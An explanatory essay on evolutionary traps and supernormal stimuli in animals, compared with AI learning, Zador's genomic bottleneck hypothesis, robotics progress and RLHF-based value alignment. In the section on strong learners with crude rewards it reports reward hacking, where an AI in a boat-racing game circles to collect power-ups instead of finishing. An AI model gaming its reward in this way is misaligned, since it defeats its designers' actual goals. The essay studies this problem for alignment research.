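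A preference for "bigger" or "redder" takes less information to specify than a preference for a particular size or shade, and it works well as long as the extremes never occur. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, researchers offered printed replicas of snail shells to cichlid fish that live in empty shells. The most extreme replicas were three standard deviations above the average for natural shells. The most common pattern was an open-ended preference, in which the fish favoured the most exaggerated shells on offer. The paper suggests that such preferences evolve when animals gain more from choosing slightly exaggerated versions than they lose from choosing overly exaggerated ones. In nature, the fish would rarely find a shell extreme enough to do harm.

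This is underspecification too, since ancestral birds encountered no giant cubes that would have set a limit on their preference. An exaggerated stimulus doesn't always strengthen the response, however. Researchers expected recordings of begging cuckoo chicks to make barn swallow parents bring more food, but *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that the parents didn't, and that the males brought food less often.

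The human appetite for sugar follows the same pattern. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* expresses it as a rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. When the appetite evolved, sweetness usually meant ripe fruit. Refined sugar provides the same energy, so the rule fails because it has no upper limit. An artificial sweetener is more like the beer bottle, because it has the taste without the energy. This account of how the appetite evolved is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about past diets, and no experiment has tested it the way Tinbergen tested his gulls.

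### Roads that look like water

Researchers have measured a look-alike unusually precisely for a parasite in East Asia. Hairworms grow inside praying mantises but have to reproduce in water. They make the mantis seek out horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Water reflects this light strongly. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024) measured how polarised the reflections from different surfaces were. A body of water was more likely than not to be permanent if its reflections were more than 23 per cent polarised. The last column of this table gives an estimate of how often each surface would pass that threshold, assuming that the measurements follow a bell curve.

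| Surface | Average polarisation | Share above 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent water | 38% | 93% |
| Water that dries up | 13% | 19% |
| Asphalt road | 30% | 75% |

A single threshold therefore separates safe water from puddles well, which is what the worms' ancestors needed, but most roads pass it too. At the sites where the researchers could compare the two, more than 80 per cent of the mantises on asphalt carried worms, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of those in trees. In a greenhouse, infected mantises also walked on a strip of asphalt more often than on strips of cement, which reflected less polarised light. More observations of ponds and puddles could only have refined the threshold, so the worms' mistake is underspecification. Sawada and colleagues don't know whether the mistake is reducing the worm population.

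Sea turtle hatchlings make a similar mistake when they crawl from the nest to the sea at night. In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) examined 1,048 Florida nests from which hatchlings had emerged. At 377 of them (36 per cent), at least five hatchlings had gone the wrong way. On average, just over half the hatchlings from an affected nest went the wrong way, and only 39 per cent of these reached the water. Artificial light was the main cause, and it also affects hatchlings that have reached the water. For *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, researchers tracked 40 green turtle hatchlings with small transmitters and exposed half to a light. Of the tracks recorded in artificial light, 88 per cent headed towards it.

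Before electric lighting, the sea was reliably brighter than the dunes, so sea turtle hatchlings could find it by crawling towards the light. A rule that also distinguished moonlit water from a lit hotel would have made no difference to their survival, so this is another case of underspecification.

### Breeding by the calendar

Chen and Macosko use caribou to show how an innate drive can become harmful. Caribou time their spring migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature, so in a warmer climate the plants can grow before the caribou arrive. In *Climate change reduces reproductive success of an Arctic herbivore through trophic mismatch*, Post and Forchhammer studied a population in West Greenland where average spring temperatures had risen by more than 4°C. More calves died, and calf production fell fourfold.

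The caribou weren't simply following a fixed calendar, though. *Climate change and mammals* reports that over 13 years the start of calving moved 3.82 days earlier and the start of plant growth 4.59 days, a difference of less than a day. But Post and Forchhammer argue that the gap was much larger in the last five years, the only ones with continuous measurements.

Other herds have done better. In northern Alaska, Gustine, Barboza and colleagues (2017), in *Advancing the match-mismatch framework for large herbivores in the Arctic*, found that the start of the growing season had moved 7 to 12 days earlier since 1970, while caribou still gave birth in the first week of June. Yet the nitrogen content of their food, a measure of its quality, was no lower at calving or at peak milk production than in 1977. The mothers also rely on reserves from the previous summer and autumn, so a few days' difference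 in spring matters less. Tveraa, Stien and colleagues (2013), in *Population Densities, Vegetation Green-Up, and Plant Productivity*, found that early springs were good for calves in 19 Norwegian reindeer populations. Giesen, Hepler and colleagues (2026), in *A migratory herbivore responds to rapid changes in food supply*, note that caribou combine day length with other cues. So although the Greenland herd may have suffered from a mismatch, caribou in general are a weak example of one.

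Great tits in the Netherlands are another example. They prefer to feed their chicks caterpillars, and *Global climate change and invariable photoperiods* reports that the chicks no longer hatch when food is most plentiful. A breeding date tied to day length comes closer to overfitting than any of the cases above, because the date suits a past climate. A fixed date would often have failed in a lineage that had lived through many warm and cold periods in quick succession. But "breed at this day length" is a very short rule, so even a short rule can be overfitted if its one setting comes from too few climates.

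Overfitting should also make animals miss good opportunities, for example by rejecting anything that lacks some irrelevant feature of their old habitat. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* lists cases of animals avoiding high-quality restored habitat or ignoring new foods. Some of these may reflect overfitted preferences, though a general fear of unfamiliar things would have the same effect. Missed opportunities are easier to overlook than deaths, such as those of turtles on roads, so published cases probably make underspecification seem more dominant than it is.

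### How common are evolutionary traps?

To prove that a trap exists, researchers have to show that animals choose an option at least as readily as the alternatives, and that the animals choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Robertson and Blumstein found 594 papers on the subject, but only 43 met both conditions for species with a known conservation status. Those 43 papers covered 100 species, about half of them threatened with extinction. Robertson and Blumstein can't tell whether traps endanger these animals or biologists are more likely to study rare ones. At least one population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly has died out because of a trap.

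Surveys of particular environments give mixed results. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed studies of birds breeding among introduced plants and found evidence of traps in 39 per cent of the articles that looked for them. *What do we know (and need to know)* (2021) combined 38 papers on 29 species in and around towns. Many species preferred the more built-up habitats and did at least as well there, so towns were more often safe habitats than traps. Results varied widely between studies, however. *Ecological traps* (2016) notes that most research has compared a few neighbouring patches of habitat, which reveals little about effects on whole populations.

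These figures can't provide a failure rate for innate values, because researchers tend to look for traps where they suspect them, and studies of town dwellers leave out animals that can't tolerate towns. They do show that many inherited preferences still work in places unlike those in a species' past. Australian bush rats, for example, respond more strongly to an unfamiliar predator if it is closely related to one they know. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* also cites the hypothesis that prey cope better with new predators if their ancestors faced many kinds, which we would expect if varied environments produce more general rules.

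### Can other drives, learning or detail prevent traps?

An animal with several drives or cues might avoid a trap because one of them still steers it away. If three cues each have an independent 20 per cent chance of misleading the animal, all three do so together only 0.8 per cent of the time. But a single change can make several cues misleading at once. Turtle hatchlings move towards short-wavelength light and away from dark silhouettes such as dunes, and artificial lights both attract them and make the horizon over the sea harder to see. Human drives can also fail together. Chen and Macosko mention inborn drives to eat calorie-rich food and to save energy, both of which lead to weight gain in a world of processed sugar and desk jobs.

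Learning can correct an animal's response to a cue only if the animal survives its mistake, notices the result and experiences it as bad. A hatchling that crawls onto a road may not get another attempt. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond usually leaves before the pond dries up, so it never learns that its tadpoles died. For gannets, learning makes the mistake worse. They learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which is easy food for an adult but unsuitable for chicks. To correct this, a gannet would have to learn to avoid food that its reward system treats as good.

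How animals acquire a preference also affects how long a trap lasts. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that a preference fixed by genes can create a very stable trap. If young animals learn to prefer the kind of place where they grew up, the few born in the better habitat will return to it and leave more offspring, so the trap weakens. Animals that choose habitats by how well they do there should avoid traps altogether, if they judge this accurately.

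A more detailed cue could have helped the beetles. They already used size, colour and texture, and according to Robertson and Blumstein, males stopped courting the bottles after the manufacturer removed the bumps. Requiring bumps had therefore protected the beetles from most of the world's bottles, which are smooth. But no list of features can exclude every future object, and people can deliberately copy a detailed cue. Robertson et al. (2017) report that pest-control traps can be highly specific to one species, so even a cue that identifies a single species can be copied.

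Switching to a different cue can exchange one weakness for another. Following temperature might not make caribou better off. Lake sturgeon time their spawning by temperature and the phases of the moon, and *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links climate-related changes in that timing to lower survival among their larvae.

### A strong learner with a crude reward

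Chen and Macosko compare traps to reward hacking in AI. In a well-known example, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to steer in circles and collect power-ups, which earned more points than finishing the race. Chen and Macosko argue that any powerful learning system will exploit a reward that doesn't match its designer's goal or, if the system evolved, its evolutionary fitness.

Stronger learning makes a crude cue safer if the cue only predicts a reward and the reward itself is sound. A rat that learns quickly will soon stop approaching a lever that no longer brings food. If the cue is itself the reward, as sweetness is, better learning makes the animal better at getting sweetness. A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an animal tries n options and settles on the most rewarding. Ordinary options have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their rewards match.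 One option in a thousand is a look-alike that is more rewarding than any ordinary option but worth nothing. The expected true value of the animal's choice is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.999^{n}$$

The fraction is the expected value of the best of n ordinary options, and the other factor is the chance that none of the n is a look-alike. Their product is 0.90 after 10 tries, peaks at 0.94 after 31, and falls to 0.37 after 1,000. A better search finds better food or mates up to a point, after which the animal is increasingly likely to find the option that only seems better.

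People are also unusual in being able to make look-alikes, whereas beetles merely encountered beer bottles that humans had made. Humans learned to refine sugar because they liked sweetness, and companies now design products to appeal to the same inborn drives. A strong learner can change its own environment until its inherited values no longer fit. People who understand that sugar is harming them can refuse it, but only if they care about something else, such as their health, because intelligence alone doesn't change the innate reward for sweetness.

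Compact wiring may have kept Shuvaev and colleagues' half-cheetahs from tumbling, but it probably wouldn't have kept the boat from going in circles, since steering in circles may well be simpler than racing.

Chen and Macosko suggest a different remedy. Evolution gave animals many opposing drives that keep one another in check, and they think AI may be difficult to align because powerful learners are trained without anything comparable. They call this "architectural under-specification". No experiment has tested their proposal yet. In the model above, if look-alikes make up a share r of all options, the best number of tries is about 1/√r. Extra drives that rule out 99 of every 100 look-alikes would therefore raise it only tenfold, from about 31 to about 316.

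## What has the progress of AI since 2019 shown about the hypothesis?

Zador wrote his 2019 paper partly to advise AI researchers. He pointed out that no machine could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and he doubted that enlarging the networks of the time would change this. AI also couldn't match a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He suggested aiming for the intelligence of a mouse first. The human brain seems to work on the same principles as a mouse's, so he thought the step from mouse to human might be small. He also argued that only a machine structured much like a brain could do everything people do.

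### Mathematics before dishwashers

AI reached advanced mathematics before it could reliably clear a kitchen, and without anyone needing to build an artificial mouse first. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's language model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Large language models use the transformer, a general-purpose design that, as Asterisk notes, owes little to the brain.

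Zador quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought a recent trick and "not all that intrinsically difficult". The proof fits that remark. Moravec also thought that human reasoning works only because it rests on a billion years of evolved skill in seeing and moving. Claude has no evolutionary past of its own, although it learned from text written by people who have one.

Companies have an obvious reason to work on only one of Zador's three examples, loading a dishwasher. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot that unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, then reloads the machine and starts it, taking four minutes and 61 separate actions with no human help. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* reports that an earlier version had learned to load dishes from additional data, with "no new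 algorithms".

These are a company's demonstrations, and they don't show how often the robot fails. Long tasks demand great reliability. If each of the 61 actions succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the robot could never recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing would be

$$0.99^{61}\approx 0.54$$

A robot that notices its mistakes can do better, but even simulated kitchens are still difficult for some systems. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) describes a system that moved an object from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts but loaded a dishwasher in 7 of 30.

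Real homes are harder still. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, rents out cleaning robots in a pilot programme open to 1,000 households. People steer the robots remotely for much of the work, though a co-founder says they can already vacuum and mop by themselves. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) describes a first visit on which the robot struggled with the front stairs and left early. Experts told CBS News (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*) that wider use would take years.

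The gap may close quickly. *ASPIRE* (2026) tested general-purpose models on simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time to open a low drawer, and it left a mug on top of a microwave. The later Opus 5.5 opened the drawer in 90 per cent of trials.

Zador was therefore right that everyday movement is hard, but wrong to expect that machines would need to master it before they could reason. His doubt about scaling is harder to judge, because companies changed their methods while they enlarged their models. For example, Patel notes that companies now reward language models for solving maths problems and passing software tests. Zador's claim that only a brain-like machine could match all human abilities also remains unsettled while robots still struggle with stairs.

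### Copying every weight

Zador contrasted the genomic bottleneck with transfer learning, which usually reuses most or all of a trained network's connections. AI companies have mostly reused connections, and every copy of a language model starts with all the original's weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, about 2,700 times the capacity of the human genome.

Patel suggests a reason the best design could differ between machines and animals. Engineers can copy a digital mind exactly, so anything they build into it benefits every copy, whereas animals have to learn most things again in each generation.

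AI's progress can therefore be read as showing that broad generalisation doesn't need a genome-sized bottleneck. If so, rebuilding a trained model from a much smaller description would save storage but wouldn't make the model better at unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could test this by generating the weights of one large model from g-networks of several sizes, training each version until all did equally well on the old tasks, and then comparing them on new ones. Shuvaev and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with photographs and found a modest benefit from compression in the early layers.

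Uncompressed models have succeeded, so a bottleneck isn't necessary, but animals may still benefit from theirs. The compression experiments with language models also showed that a model's file size overstates how much information training has put into it.

Some useful abilities are already small enough to fit into a genome. The network that keeps Figure's robot balanced and coordinates its limbs has 10 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 20 megabytes, less than 3 per cent of what the human genome can hold. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A limit the size of the human genome would hardly constrain a network this small, so it couldn't be what makes the network general.

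### Pretraining as evolution

The other reading starts from Zador's remark that researchers might as well call supervised learning "supervised evolution". A newborn animal already has circuits that evolution fitted to the world, while a network with random weights has no such circuits. Pretraining, the long first stage of learning from broad data, would correspond mostly to evolution, and only the later training to an animal's life. If so, a network without pretraining should cope badly with new surroundings, and a pretrained one should need little further experience.

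Figure has tested something close to this. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports on trials in which robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They had practised these tasks, but only elsewhere. Robots whose network had first learned from a large dataset of human behaviour completed 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version without that stage. Figure kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same.

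This is good evidence that earlier experience helps in unfamiliar places. But it can't distinguish between the two readings, because the pretrained robots kept all their weights. Pretraining could fill the same role as evolution without any bottleneck.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution is also loose, because the training data record what people have already learned. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. The robots learn from adults who already know how to fold towels, and language models learn from what people wrote after years of education. A foal does not inherit what trained horses have learned, so pretraining resembles human culture at least as much as it resembles evolution.

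Patel also asked Marblestone why, if evolution is like pretraining, so little information passes through the genome. Marblestone replied that evolution probably put little into the starting weights of the cortex and much more into inborn behaviours and the signals that train the cortex. Patel thought this explained the genome's small size, since reward functions take little space to describe.

On this view, evolution's role was like that of an engineer who decides what a network should learn, and pretraining is the wrong comparison for much of the brain. If this view is right, better training signals should let AI learn from much less data, even if it still starts with random weights.

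### How much data do animals save?

In 2019 Zador illustrated how much more data AI systems use than children with a system trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child would have to ask a question every few seconds, day and night, to match that in a year.

Language models widen the gap. The largest model in the study by Finzi and colleagues had 12 billion parameters and learned from about 20 tokens per parameter. A token is roughly three quarters of a word. Suppose a person hears 20,000 words a day until the age of 20. The model then read more words than the person heard by a factor of

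$$\frac{12\times 10^{9}\times 20\times 0.75}{20{,}000\times 365\times 20}\approx 1{,}200$$

This ratio doesn't measure how well each learns, because the person also had 20 years of sight, touch and conversation, and the model learned facts from far more subjects than anyone could study.

A foal needs a few hours to learn to walk, while Figure's balance network learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and practised in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. If these ran at normal speed, every hour of training would provide almost 23 years of practice.

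Most of a foal's advantage over the robot presumably comes from its ancestors. If their lives count as training data, the foal's lineage used far more experience than the robot did. Yet the foal needed to inherit remarkably little information from all that experience. This shows that a compact prior can be very good, but not that it is good because it is compact, since selection also had hundreds of millions of years to improve it.

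A shortage of data could also explain why robots lag behind language models. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that chatbots could learn from the internet, but no existing archive records how hard to press on a mop or how best to grip a cup. Tau keeps its cleaning service cheap partly to collect such recordings. If data are the main obstacle, robots should become dependable as the archives grow, without any new innate structure. If robots with large archives still need thousands of examples of each new chore, while a teenager needs two or three, Zador's case for studying animal wiring will look stronger.

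### Should an AI have drives?

An AI could be able to load a dishwasher without caring whether the glasses break. Chen and Macosko compare large language models to a learning subsystem that has grown enormously without a matching steering subsystem. Developers usually add values afterwards, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge which of two answers is better, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training.

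Chen and Macosko object that this comes too late and specifies too little. They note that it often lowers performance on some benchmarks, even though people find the resulting model safer and more useful. They would prefer objectives as rich as an animal's drives. Their conclusion about values is nearly the opposite of Zador's about wiring, where he expected short rules to work better.

A rough count gives them some support. A judgement between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a million judgements supply at most 125 kilobytes, less than the 200 kilobytes estimated earlier for the drives in the human hypothalamus. Human feedback is already a narrow bottleneck, and a short objective can fail badly, as it did with the boat that circled for power-ups.

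However, those bits can specify more in a language model than in a genome. Genes can't refer to honesty or cruelty, because no brain contains the concepts before birth. A pretrained model has already learned them from text, so a few thousand judgements may be enough to indicate which ones matter. A rich set of drives also isn't much protection by itself, since Chen and Macosko's examples of drives that go wrong include the human appetites for sugar, addictive drugs and social approval.

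To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could train some copies of one pretrained model with a single reward and others with many opposing rewards, using the same number of human judgements. They would then look for reward hacking in situations unlike those in training.

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the architecture and the learning rule but have neglected the third ingredient of learning, the training signal. In Asterisk he suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. He mentions that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful about AI because a mother's instincts let a baby influence someone far more capable than itself. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks neuroscientists could turn it into a research programme.

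Byrnes studies these circuits because he doesn't expect language models to develop into general intelligence. He thinks researchers will turn instead to systems that keep learning from rewards, as brains do, and that someone will then have to write a reward function that makes such a system care about people. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models turn out to be sufficient, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety. After the mathematical results of 2026, language models look more likely to be sufficient than they did when Byrnes developed his theory. Marblestone also warns that knowing how evolution steers a human brain might not help anyone steer a superintelligence, and that mapping the circuits would take more than a few years.

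Work in robotics shows that a capable learner doesn't always need many specialised rewards. Figure's engineers used a single objective, copying recorded human movements, to train the balance network to walk, turn, crouch and reach. Imitation works when there are good examples to copy. People are the obvious examples for values, but they show kindness less reliably than they walk, so imitation may work less well there.

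*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), whose 15 authors include Zador and Marblestone, reviews several proposals, two of which concern inherited values. Researchers could train AI on a curriculum that repeats the main challenges of evolution, in the hope that it acquires safeguards like those that animals evolved. Or they could try to infer the brain's reward functions from behaviour, from networks trained on the same tasks as animals, and from comparisons between species.

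Mineault and colleagues admit that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. Even copying an admirable person wouldn't be safe, because a copy could turn out differently if it had different experiences, as identical twins do. They therefore recommend copying only selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation. This is sensible if the features can be separated. But if Chen and Macosko are right that animal drives work by restraining one another, selecting the most appealing ones would produce a combination that evolution never tested.
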